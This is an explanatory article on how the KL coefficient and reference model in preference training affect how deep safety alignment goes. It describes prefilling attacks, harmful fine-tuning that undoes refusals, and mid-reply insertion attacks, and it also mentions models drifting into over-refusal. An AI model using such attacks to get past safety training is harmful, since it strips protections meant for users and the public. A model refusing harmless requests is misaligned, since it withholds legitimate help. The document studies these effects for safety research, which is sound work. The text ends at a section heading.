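# Experiments on the KL Coefficient and the Reference Model as Tests of Safety Depth

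## What are the KL coefficient, the reference model and safety depth?

Developers train a chat model in stages, and in the later stages they usually add a term that keeps the model close to an earlier, frozen copy of itself, called the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model has moved from the reference model, and the KL coefficient, usually written β (beta), sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. A larger coefficient keeps the model closer to the reference model.

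Much safety training, which teaches a model to refuse requests such as those for help with burglary or bomb-making, happens in these same stages. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) measured how far into a reply this training reaches. In the models tested, it changed the first few words a lot and the rest only a little. Some researchers think the anchor is partly responsible. If they are right, a smaller coefficient or a different reference model should make safety training harder to get around. But loosening the anchor may only change how often a model refuses and how useful it is when it doesn't.

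### From text prediction to preferences

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens of the reply so far, $y_{<t}$, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again, so the probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it gets and rarely refuses.

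Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The developer collects example replies and trains the model to give each token in them a higher probability, given the tokens before it. Preference training then uses comparisons between answers. In the pipeline that *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes, the SFT model writes two answers to a prompt and human labellers mark the one they prefer. The developer fits a separate network, called a reward model, to these choices. It gives each answer a single score, and the gap between two scores predicts which answer a labeller would pick. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its replies score higher.

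### The KL divergence and its coefficient

For two probability distributions over the same outcomes, the KL divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

Suppose a reply to a harmful request can open only with "I cannot" or "Sure", and the reference model gives these openings probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. After safety training, the model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.354 − 0.208, or about 1.15 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). Swapping the two models changes the divergence to about 1.36. If the models were identical, it would be zero.

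The divergence between the two models' distributions over complete replies is the sum of the divergences at each token position. Each position's divergence compares the models' next-token predictions and is averaged over the replies that the trained model writes. If the models in the example continue identically after the opening, the total stays at 1.15, and all of it comes from the opening. This breakdown by position is the per-token KL, and much of the argument about safety depth depends on it.

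Preference training by reinforcement learning usually maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $r$ is the reward. At β = 0.05 the move in the example costs about 0.06 of reward, and at β = 0.5 it costs about 0.57. If the move raises the average score by 0.3, it pays at the first setting and not at the second.

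Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model producing the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), gives a similar reason, which is to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. These reasons concern the quality of the text and the reliability of the score, not how deep a refusal goes.

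Two common training methods apply the penalty in different places. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO) it sits inside the reward. The reward model's score arrives at the last token, and every token carries a deduction of

$$\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

In the example, the log ratio is 1.50 when the model opens with "I cannot" and −2.08 when it opens with "Sure", so "Sure", the rarer opening, gets a small bonus. The average of the two log ratios, weighted by how often each opening occurs, is again 1.15.

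Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples several answers to each prompt and judges each against the group's average, so it doesn't need PPO's second network. It moves the KL term from the reward to the loss. For each token it uses the estimate $\rho - \ln\rho - 1$, where $\rho$ is the reference model's probability divided by the trained model's. This gives 0.73 for "I cannot" and 4.92 for "Sure", and the average is again 1.15. Training still differs, because the model is updated using the estimate's gradient, and two papers cited in the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) show that this gradient is biased.

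For this reason, and because β only has meaning relative to the scale of the rewards, coefficients from different papers can't be compared directly. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05 for most of its PPO runs, dropped to 0.0325 with larger reward models, and tried values as low as 0.01. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, but in GRPO, where the code first rescales the rewards within each group, so its 0.04 can't be read as a slightly weaker penalty than 0.05. An experiment can only show the effect of changing β within one set-up. Some methods use no penalty, which is equivalent to setting β to zero. *ARMOR* (2026) notes that DAPO, a prominent later variant of GRPO, is one of them.

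Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same objective but needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training. It works on pairs, a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right],$$

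where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Here β is not a deduction from anything. It sets how far the model must shift its preference between the two replies, relative to the reference model, before the loss flattens out. To bring σ to 0.9 the bracket has to reach about 2.2. At β = 0.5 that takes a shift of 4.4 nats, and at β = 0.1 it takes 22. So a smaller β again means a weaker anchor. Those 22 nats can come from any tokens in the two replies, and the formula is just as well satisfied if nearly all of them come from the opening.

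### What usually serves as the reference

The reference model is usually the SFT model from which preference training starts, not the raw pretrained model. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model in DPO, and *DeepSeekMath* describes it as the usual choice for PPO. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) finds this choice almost everywhere and criticizes the field for hardly asking which model should be the reference.

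There are exceptions. When the SFT model is not available, Rafailov and colleagues build a substitute by training on the preferred replies alone. *DeepSeekMath* also tries an iterative version of GRPO that resets the reference to the current model at the start of each round. For models that write out long reasoning before they answer, the reference is usually the reasoning model before reinforcement learning, according to *BFS-PO* (2026).

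SFT data can contain refusals, in which case the KL anchor holds the model close to a reference model that already refuses. The common worry that the anchor keeps a model close to its base behaviour is therefore justified only if SFT left the probabilities of the later tokens in a harmful reply about where pretraining put them.

### How deep safety training goes

Qi and colleagues call safety alignment shallow when it changes the base model's predictions mainly over the first few output tokens, just enough to start a refusal. They tested models from the Llama-2-7B (2023) and Gemma-7B (2024) families on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, and used GPT-4 to judge whether each reply was harmful. The safety-trained Llama model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the instructions.

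They then gave such openings to base models that had received no safety training. Without a supplied opening, the Llama-2-7B base model produced harmful output on 68.6% of the instructions. When its reply had to begin with "I cannot", the rate fell to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1%. For the Gemma base model, the same two openings cut the rate from 85.4% to 8.7% and 1.0%, respectively. Pretraining text contains many refusals, so a base model learns how they usually continue. Safety training that changes only the opening of a reply can therefore come close to a good score on an ordinary test.

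To see whether real safety training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues paired the 330 instructions with harmful answers from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo. They then computed the KL divergence between the safety-trained model and its base model at each token of these answers. The divergence was much higher in the first few tokens than in later ones, so once a harmful answer was under way, the two models predicted its continuation in similar ways.

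In a 2024 preprint, Qi and colleagues began a safety-trained model's reply with the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer and let the model continue. As $k$ grew, the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%. For the Llama chat model, the share was 42.1% after five tokens, 51.5% after ten and 57.0% after forty, so most of the increase came within the first five tokens. The preprint also describes an idealised case in which the first token of a harmful answer has probability 0, but all the rest have probability 1 once that token is in place. The harmful answer as a whole then has probability 0, and the model looks perfectly safe until somebody else supplies the first token.

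These results do not yet show that the anchor makes safety shallow. Qi and colleagues tested finished models and did not vary the KL coefficient used to train them. They compared the final model with the base model, which combines the effects of SFT and preference training, so the comparison cannot separate what SFT never changed from what the anchor later held in place. They also took their measurements on harmful answers, whereas the penalty in the objective is an average over replies that the model writes itself, and a safety-trained model seldom writes harmful ones. Their own explanation does not involve the penalty. They argue that people who write SFT examples do not naturally begin a harmful answer and then refuse, and that in reinforcement learning a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever encounters a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from.

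The age of the models also limits the finding. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats it as established for current models, but newer safety methods can produce a different profile. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains reasoning models to think about safety before they answer, reports a per-token KL from the base model that stays high throughout its safety data and low on general data. The *ShallowDefend* method has the model write an assessment before it decides, and the divergence between the aligned and unaligned versions peaks around the decision and fades afterwards.

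In the same *ShallowDefend* analysis, both versions, including the unaligned one, differ from the base model at every position because they write an assessment where the base model starts answering immediately. A high, sustained KL from the base model can therefore reflect a new format as easily as deeper safety. The model's behavior after a harmful opening is better evidence of safety depth.

### The case against the anchor, and the other reading

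Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) blame the KL term most directly, writing in *Mission Impossible* that "this regularization is exactly the problem". They argue that a model can still produce harmful replies after SFT. The KL term then keeps the model close to the SFT model during preference training, so every harmful reply that was possible before preference training remains possible afterward, even if training reaches the best solution of its objective.

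This argument is about whether a whole reply keeps any probability at all, and Su and colleagues concede that the probability may fall close to zero. Experiments on the coefficient can test a hypothesis that combines this argument with Qi and colleagues' work on token positions. The hypothesis is that the anchor keeps the later tokens of a harmful reply close to the reference model, and through it to the base model, while the reward for refusing is large enough to move only the first few tokens. If so, a weaker anchor should let safety training change tokens further into the reply.

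Another interpretation is that the KL coefficient controls how far the model moves from the reference model but has little effect on where in the reply it changes. A model trained with a small coefficient might refuse more often, or become less helpful, and still comply after "Sure, here is". Su and colleagues warn in a footnote that without the penalty, a model could drift into answering everything with "I can't help you."

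Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, propose a mechanism that would favour the rival explanation. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the rest of it with some confidence, so training mainly changes the opening. They show that if the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its prediction at that position is smaller than a constant times √(2ε). The argument covers both DPO, which has a reference model, and plain SFT, whose loss contains no KL term. If the argument is right, safety training can be shallow even without an anchor to a reference model.

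The proof applies less well to real models than it appears to, because it describes the start of training and assumes a base model that is nearly certain of each later token. When Lyu and colleagues measured Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probabilities rose sharply after the opening but settled at what they describe as around 0.5. With ε = 0.5, the square root equals 1 and the bound no longer restricts anything. They present the measurement as support for a softer version of the claim, which seems fair. The mechanism is plausible and could operate alongside the anchor.

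### Tests that could tell them apart

In a prefilling attack, which Qi and colleagues used, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply in a compliant tone and lets the model continue. Harmful fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it on harmful examples until it stops refusing. Qi and colleagues undid the Llama chat model's refusals this way within six training steps. Both attacks are usually measured by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that end in a harmful reply.

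An experiment also needs to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests such as how to kill a stuck computer process. A model that refuses everything scores perfectly on an ordinary safety test, so a drop in plain harmfulness at a lower β is no evidence of depth. If the anchor to the reference model keeps safety shallow, lowering β should reduce the ASR after ten or forty prefilled tokens without a matching rise in over-refusal. If the other explanation is right, refusals and helpfulness will change with β, but the ASR after a long harmful opening will stay about the same.

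Harmful fine-tuning needs its own test, because fine-tuning on harmful data can still break a model that resists prefilling well. Qi and colleagues found this in a model they had trained on refusals that begin partway through a harmful answer. The hypothesis is about safety training, where it favours a weaker anchor. During later fine-tuning, the reference can be the safety-trained model itself, and Qi and colleagues' constrained fine-tuning loss uses a strong anchor on the first few tokens to preserve that model's refusals.

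## What should a smaller KL coefficient change in theory?

The exact solution to the KL-penalised objective shows what a smaller coefficient, β, would do to a perfectly trained model. It would make recovery from a harmful opening more likely if recovery earns more reward than compliance, but otherwise it would not help. Real training falls short of this solution, and several researchers think that this shortfall, rather than the anchor to the reference model, causes shallow safety.

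### The optimal model after a harmful opening

For a single prompt, training has to choose a probability π(y) for every possible reply so as to maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, while the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation: add a multiplier for the constraint, set the derivative for each reply to zero and rearrange. This leaves ln π(y) = ln π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + a constant, or

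$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The result is older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the same form to statistical physics and to control theory, and notes that the literature on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

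A reply's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β), so a smaller β magnifies differences in reward. If two replies have equal rewards, their relative odds are the same as under the reference model for any β.

A prefilling attack fixes the opening *o* and leaves the model to choose the continuation *c*. Conditioning the optimum on that opening gives

$$\pi^*(c\mid x,o)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c\mid x,o)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,o,c)/\beta\big)}{\sum_{c'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c'\mid x,o)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,o,c')/\beta\big)}.$$

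The probability of the opening cancels, so the result doesn't depend on how rare training has made "Sure, here is". If every continuation of those words earns the same reward, the exponentials cancel too, and the model continues exactly as the reference model would, whether β is 1 or 0.001. If continuations that turn back to a refusal earn Δ more reward than those that comply, the odds of recovery are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(Δ/β).

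Suppose the reference model refuses a harmful request outright 30% of the time and recovers 2% of the time after a harmful opening. An outright refusal earns 1 more unit of reward than compliance.

| β | Outright refusals, no prefill | Recovery after a prefill, if it earns nothing extra | Recovery after a prefill, if it earns 1 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 54% | 2% | 5% |
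| 0.2 | 98% | 2% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 2% | 99.8% |

The refusal figures assume that recovery earns no extra reward. In that case, lowering β turns a model that usually complies into one that almost always refuses, but it doesn't change the model's resistance to prefilling. All of the KL divergence comes from the choice of opening. It is 0.12 nats at β = 1 and 1.11 at β = 0.2, and it can't exceed ln(1/0.3), or about 1.20, the value at which the model always refuses. So if the reward doesn't depend on recovery, the optimum at any coefficient shows the same concentration of KL in the first tokens that Qi and colleagues measured.

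If recovery earns as much as an outright refusal, the last column applies and the anchor does limit depth. Outright refusals then level off at about 95.5%. The remaining replies nearly all begin harmfully and turn back, since the optimum leaves the odds between two equally good replies alone. (No reply's probability reaches exactly zero either, which is the property that Su, Kempe and Ullrich object to.)

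*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the same solution in token-by-token form. At each position, the optimal model multiplies the reference probability of a token by exp(V/β), where V summarises the rewards still reachable after that token. A reward for refusing at token 60 can therefore change the prediction at token 10, so in principle the objective has no built-in limit on depth.

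### How little the objective gains from recovery

In practice the incentive is weak. The best score any model can reach on the penalised objective is β ln Z(x), an identity that *Exponential families from a single KL identity* also derives. In the example, with β = 0.1 and a reward of 1 for recovery, that score is 0.884. A model that chooses its openings as well as possible but continues after a harmful one just as the reference model does can score at most 0.880. The model that scores 0.884 recovers from a prefill 99.8% of the time and the other model 2% of the time, yet their scores differ by less than 0.005. The gap is also below 0.01 at β = 0.2 and β = 1.

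The reason, as Qi and colleagues explained, is that a model that has learned to refuse seldom samples a harmful opening. Early in training, 98% of the continuations of a harmful opening comply, so training makes such openings rarer before the model has had much chance to learn what to do after one. Once outright refusals reach 99.99%, about one reply in 9,400 begins harmfully. A run that sampled 100,000 replies at that point would contain about eleven harmful openings and, at a 2% recovery rate, most likely no recoveries for training to reinforce. This is a problem for anyone hoping to gain depth by lowering β, because the small coefficient that makes recovery so likely at the optimum also drives refusals up quickly, and the model then samples too few harmful openings to learn to recover from them.

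A small β can also lead the model to settle on a few replies. With a reward of 1 for acceptable replies and 0 for the rest, the optimum approaches the reference model restricted to its acceptable replies, with all their variety, as β shrinks. A real network may be unable to represent that distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the qualitative prediction that training then tends to put nearly all the probability on a few acceptable outputs, which is easier. At a small β, any gain in the share of acceptable replies outweighs the distance from the reference model. In safety training, the easy output would be one stock refusal, which earns full reward. The model would learn each word of it only as a continuation of the refusal's own opening, so it would get no practice at recovering from "Sure, here is".

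### What β does in DPO

DPO has the same optimum as the KL-penalized reward objective. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula for that optimum so that β times the log ratio of model to reference probabilities replaces the reward, then fit this quantity to the preference pairs. The loss depends only on the difference between the two replies' log ratios, so β does not simply penalize measured KL. If an update lowers the log probability of both replies by 3 nats, the loss stays the same, even though the model has shifted probability to replies outside the pair.

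β doesn't fix a stopping point either. When the data prefer the refusal every time for a given prompt, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, at any β above zero. How far the model travels then depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well, and the measured KL need not follow the coefficient in any simple way.

β sets how soon a pair stops contributing to the update. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) derive this for refusals in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*. Let C be how much further the safe reply's logit (the raw score that the network turns into a probability) has risen above the reference than the harmful reply's has. The effective learning rate on the pair is at most about exp(−βC). At C = 10, this bound is 0.37 for β = 0.1 and 0.007 for β = 0.5. The exact weight, 1/(1 + exp(βC)), starts at 0.5 for any β and has fallen to 0.27 and 0.007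 at C = 10, so the pair has almost stopped contributing at the larger β.

Zhao and colleagues treat a whole reply as if it were one token. In a real reply, the lead is a sum over tokens, and the same weight multiplies each token's update. An opening that contributes the full 10 nats by itself will therefore stop learning on the rest of the reply too. With a smaller β, training continues to update the later tokens for longer, so it could deepen safety in DPO even if the looser pull towards the reference had no effect.

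Unlike reinforcement learning, DPO also trains on rejected replies that are harmful answers written out in full. This makes the later tokens of those answers less likely in exactly the contexts that a prefill creates. But making one harmful token less likely doesn't determine which token replaces it, and Zhao and colleagues warn that the probability may go to replies the data never covered.

Papers disagree even on which direction counts as more alignment. For Rafailov and colleagues a larger β holds the model closer to the reference. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, treats a larger β as stronger preference optimisation and calls it "higher alignment pressure". The gradient, which is the direction and size of the update to the model's weights, lends something to both readings. It carries an extra factor of β in front, so at the start of training β = 0.5 pushes five times as hard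 as β = 0.1. The two draw level at a lead of about 5 nats, and at 10 nats the smaller coefficient pushes about eight times as hard. (Optimisers such as AdamW, which Zhao and colleagues use, rescale the gradient and probably wash out much of the initial difference.)

Comparing DPO runs requires knowing whether a paper's reported preference margin includes the factor β, as the bracket in the DPO loss does. Pollanen trained Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, for 200 steps at each of thirteen coefficients. The final margin was 1.4 at β = 0.0005, rose to 7.3 at 0.008, fell to 4.5 at 0.012 and climbed again to 8.3 at 0.1. If this margin includes β, dividing it out gives shifts of about 2,800, 910, 375 and 83 nats, so the model trained at the largest coefficient has the highest margin but has moved least.

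### Young's harm horizon

*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) is the most formal attempt to explain shallow safety through gradients. Its objective is λ times the expected harm of a reply plus the KL divergence from the base model. The KL term has a fixed weight of 1, so λ corresponds to 1/β, and raising λ is equivalent to lowering the KL coefficient β.

Young tracks the expected harm of the finished reply as each token arrives. At position *t*, the gradient of expected harm is the covariance, over possible next tokens, between the expected harm after a token and the change in the weights that would make that token more likely. The covariance is zero if no available token would change the expected harm. Young defines the harm horizon as the position *k* after which this is always true. The first *k* tokens determine how harmful the reply is, so the harm term contributes nothing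 to training at later positions.

That theorem leaves out the KL term, whose gradient is zero while the model still equals the base model and afterwards pulls the model back towards it. Removing the term would let later positions change but wouldn't push them towards refusal, so weakening it can't create depth past the horizon. Before the horizon, the coefficient does matter in Young's analysis. The per-token KL is at most of order λ² times the position's "harm information", the average variance in expected harm that the token there accounts for. Halving β would roughly quadruple the KL in the opening tokens but leave it at zero wherever harm information is zero.

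The λ² rule holds only when λ is small, meaning the anchor is strong. In the worked example, the leading term is 0.105λ² nats, which is close to the true value of 0.12 at β = 1. At β = 0.1 it gives 10.5 nats, but the true value is 1.20. Published coefficients are often 0.1 or lower, so the rule is a poor guide to the range a sweep would cover, at least when rewards differ by about 1. The claim about positions past the horizon doesn't depend on this approximation, because the exact optimum gives the same result at every β.

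The result depends on there being a harm horizon. Under a strict horizon, a reply that opens with "Sure" and then refuses counts as exactly as harmful as one that complies, which is the case in the table column that stays at 2%. A judge who read the whole reply would rate the refusal as less harmful, and the harm information in the example would then be 0.202 at the opening and 0.014 afterwards, which is small but not zero. If training makes harmful openings a thousand times rarer than refusals, the later figure drops to about 0.00002. The signal fades because the model rarely produces a harmful opening, although the difference in harm between recovering and complying is as large as before. Young's conclusion that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well they are optimised, is therefore too strong. When recovery gets a higher reward than compliance, perfect optimisation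 at β = 0.1 does produce deep alignment, and the obstacle is that training rarely samples the replies it would need to learn from. Young concedes in the limitations section that a learned reward model may have its own harm horizon or score unusual replies unreliably, so which case applies is an empirical question.

An appendix considers the effect of using the same weights at every position, which means that training the opening also shifts later predictions. Young argues that these shifts are irrelevant to safety, so late KL can rise while recovery stays at the base model's level. This prediction is worth testing, but the proof doesn't fully establish it. The proof shows that the late shifts have zero covariance with expected harm, which is true of any shift once expected harm has stopped varying. Shared weights might still make "I cannot" more likely at every position. *SAVeR²* reports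 high late KL but doesn't measure recovery at the same positions, so its results can't confirm or refute the prediction.

Young's remedy adds a penalty for failing to produce recovery tokens after harmful openings drawn from a separate source. The optimum then shifts the log-odds of recovery by a fixed amount, which plays the same role as Δ/β above. Young calls this amount β, so a larger β in Young's formula means more recovery.

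### Predictable tokens and late positions

Lyu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a different premise, the predictability of a refusal's later words. Their full theorem extends the argument from the first update to a whole run, for both SFT and DPO. It requires a cap on the product of learning rate, number of steps and gradient size. β appears in the DPO loss, but in the proof it only affects how large the gradients can be. A long run with a small β might well exceed the cap, because a small β keeps the gradients from vanishing.

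The experiments by Lyu and colleagues are stronger evidence than the theorem. They trained the Llama-2-7B chat model further on plain refusals by SFT, with no KL term and with half the weight of the loss on ordinary instruction data. A prefill of 25 harmful tokens still succeeded 75.3% of the time. When they instead trained the same model on refusals that follow a 50-token harmful opening, the prefill succeeded 3.8% of the time. So training without an explicit anchor left safety shallow, and changing the data deepened it. However, the starting model already had standard safety training, and the ordinary data may have kept it close to that starting point, much as an anchor would.

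They also found that recovery at the start of a reply doesn't carry over fully to the middle. In a random insertion attack, the attacker inserts a harmful span partway through a refusal. With 25-token spans, this succeeded against the second model 18.4% of the time. Training on such insertions cut that rate to 2.7%, and the resulting model had a prefilling ASR of 6.5%. If a sweep tests only openings, researchers could mistake protection of the first fifty tokens for a general ability to recover.

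Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* that safety training remains incomplete on later tokens because of their position. In their account, early tokens get strong gradients because they influence everything after them, while the signal for later tokens decays. They present this as a property of all autoregressive training, including SFT and DPO. The loss they analyse is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which has no KL term or β.

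This claim is hard to accept as it stands. Pretraining uses the same loss, and models still learn to predict late tokens well. Each token has its own term in the loss, however late it comes in the text. The important factor seems to be how surprising the token is. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 harmful answers, the first few tokens had by far the highest loss and by far the largest gradients. This result fits Lyu and colleagues' explanation better than a general decay with position.

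The evidence for incomplete learning has problems too. Bach and colleagues count "base-favored" tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does, and treat them as a sign of unfinished training. But probabilities add up to one, so any two models that differ must have some of these tokens, and only a model identical to its base would have none. They also compare the Llama-3.1-8B base model with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is from an earlier release, so part of the difference may be unrelated to safety.

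The decoding experiment by Bach and colleagues is more useful here. At each step, they lowered the scores of base-favored tokens in proportion to the gap between the safety-trained model and its base model. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this cut the success rate of a four-token prefill from 47.5% to 0.2%, with mostly small changes on general benchmarks. In the optimum formula, the gap between a trained model and its reference is proportional to 1/β, so widening the gap roughly imitates a smaller coefficient. The match is only rough because they widened the gap only for some tokens and measured it from the base model. Still, the method could hardly have worked unless safety training had already shifted the model's predictions slightly towards refusal after a harmful opening. That counts against a strict harm horizon, at least four tokens in.

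They also built a training method on the same idea, which reduced prefilling ASR from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The method trains on 330 harmful requests with their harmful answers, which puts the model in situations that ordinary safety training skips. The earlier lack of training in those situations would explain the gain just as well as weak gradients do.

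### What a sweep should find

The accounts lead to different expectations about what happens when a researcher trains the same model at several KL coefficients, with everything else fixed, and prefills each version with a long harmful opening.

| Account | ASR after a long harmful opening, as β falls | Further sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum, recovery earns more | Falls steeply | Log-odds of recovery rise in a straight line with 1/β |
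| Exact optimum, recovery earns nothing extra | Stays at the reference model's level | Outright refusals rise; a different reference model changes the ASR |
| Young | No change past the harm horizon | Late per-token KL can grow without more recovery |
| Lyu and colleagues | Little change in runs of similar length | SFT with no KL term is just as shallow |
| Bach and colleagues | Little change, since β has no role | Extra training on late tokens helps at any β |
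| Zhao and colleagues (DPO only) | May fall, as later tokens keep learning for longer | The effect shrinks if runs stop at the same lead C |

The straight line in the first row is the most precise of these predictions. In the worked example, the log-odds of recovery are −3.9 for the reference model, −2.9 at β = 1, 1.1 at β = 0.2 and 6.1 at β = 0.1, and the slope against 1/β is the reward gap Δ. A researcher can measure that gap separately by using the reward model to score recovered and compliant replies to the same prompts. If the gap is near zero, theory gives no reason to expect a smaller coefficient to increase safety depth.

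If the gap is large and the ASR still doesn't change, sampling is the likely cause. Repeating the sweep with some training replies that start from a harmful opening would test this. If the ASR changes with β only in that version, the anchor does limit recovery, but ordinary training never gets far enough for the limit to matter.

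## What happens to refusals and helpfulness when the coefficient is varied?

Changing the KL coefficient affects how often a model gives harmful replies and how well it handles ordinary tasks, but the direction of the effect differs across published sweeps. The smallest coefficient produced the fewest harmful replies in one reinforcement-learning experiment but the most toxic text in one DPO experiment. Researchers don't count harmful replies in most sweeps, because they usually tune the coefficient for a better reward or benchmark score and report that score.

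### Thirteen coefficients and three model families

Pollanen's sweep, the densest, is one of the sweeps that did not measure safety. It applied the same DPO recipe to LLaMA-2-7B, Qwen-1.5-7B and Mistral-7B, at β values from 0.0005 to 0.1. Every run started from a fresh copy of the base model and took 200 steps of four preference pairs each, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The runs trained only LoRA weights, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. Pollanen does not name the preference data, so it is unclear whether any pairs concerned safety.

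The scores come from 14 short probes of logic, arithmetic, output format, negation and sycophancy. Each score is a difference in log probability, averaged per token, and it is positive when the model favours the right answer. These are some of Mistral's scores, from one run at each coefficient:

| β | Logic | Format | Sycophancy | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −0.40 | 4.44 | 1.09 | 4.25 |
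| 0.006 | −0.23 | −1.11 | −0.70 | 3.75 |
| 0.008 | 0.16 | −1.11 | 1.29 | 3.61 |
| 0.009 | −0.06 | −1.00 | 1.55 | 3.83 |
| 0.010 | 0.04 | −0.90 | 1.25 | 3.66 |
| 0.012 | 0.15 | −1.09 | 0.87 | 3.67 |
| 0.015 | −0.04 | −1.14 | 1.30 | 3.48 |
| 0.100 | −0.38 | −1.24 | −0.09 | 2.02 |

Mistral's logic score is above zero only at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012. Pollanen calls this a phase transition, meaning an abrupt reorganisation of the model's abilities within a narrow range of β. The evidence is weak. The score dips below zero at 0.009, inside the band. When Pollanen repeated the run at β = 0.006 with five random seeds, the logic score had a standard deviation of about 0.13, which is close to the height of the band. The score also averages only three questions. At β = 0.01 they scored −0.62, 2.38 and −1.62, so one syllogism keeps the average positive. Pollanen does warn that the edges of the band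 depend on the seed.

The format score changes far more, dropping from 4.44 at β = 0.0005 to −0.62 at 0.001 and staying negative at larger values. The sweep includes no scores for the untrained model and no measured KL divergence, so it isn't clear whether the smallest coefficient preserved this skill or improved it. Benchmark results can also differ from probe results. Mistral did best on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, at β = 0.02, where Pollanen describes the logic scores as strongly negative. The logic score in the main run at that setting was only −0.02.

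The other two families responded differently. LLaMA's logic score stayed negative across the sweep, although its format and sycophancy scores moved. To check whether the learning rate was too low, Pollanen tried three rates, the highest twenty times the lowest, at each of three coefficients. The logic score was negative in all nine runs. Qwen's scores changed gradually. A coefficient that works well for one model may therefore work poorly for another, even with the same recipe.

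For LLaMA, the runs with the largest final preference margins had the worst logic scores (a correlation of −0.91 over the thirteen coefficients). Pollanen therefore warns against choosing β by the margin, which seems right. But if the reported margin is multiplied by β, some of the correlation may come from β itself.

None of the 14 probes tests refusal or harmful compliance. The closest are the two sycophancy probes, which test whether the model resists false claims, such as that the Earth is flat. The sweep therefore can't show a change in refusals or safety depth. Its variation between seeds is still a good reason to distrust small differences in sweeps that measure safety.

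Pollanen's second experiment tested whether lowering β again undoes the damage from a larger coefficient. One group of Mistral runs trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01. The other trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01. Averaged over five seeds, the first group scored 0.29 on logic and −0.76 on format, while the second scored −0.12 and −1.02. Pollanen calls this hysteresis, a term from physics for a state that depends on the path taken to reach it.

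Training length could also explain the result, since the second group trained for twice as many steps. Preference training can erode other skills at any coefficient, so Pollanen's point that the extra training made the model worse does not strengthen the case for the coefficient. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a 3-billion-parameter model kept getting worse at translation and reading comprehension as its reward rose. Pollanen did not run a third group with 400 steps at β = 0.01, which would have separated the two causes.

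The statistics are also borderline. The paired t-test gave p = 0.032 for logic and 0.021 for format, but 0.109 for sycophancy, with no stated correction for testing several skills. A rank-based test gave 0.0625 for logic, the lowest value that test can give with five pairs. The loss may well be real, but the experiment doesn't show that the larger coefficient caused it.

### Older sweeps of reward and forgetting

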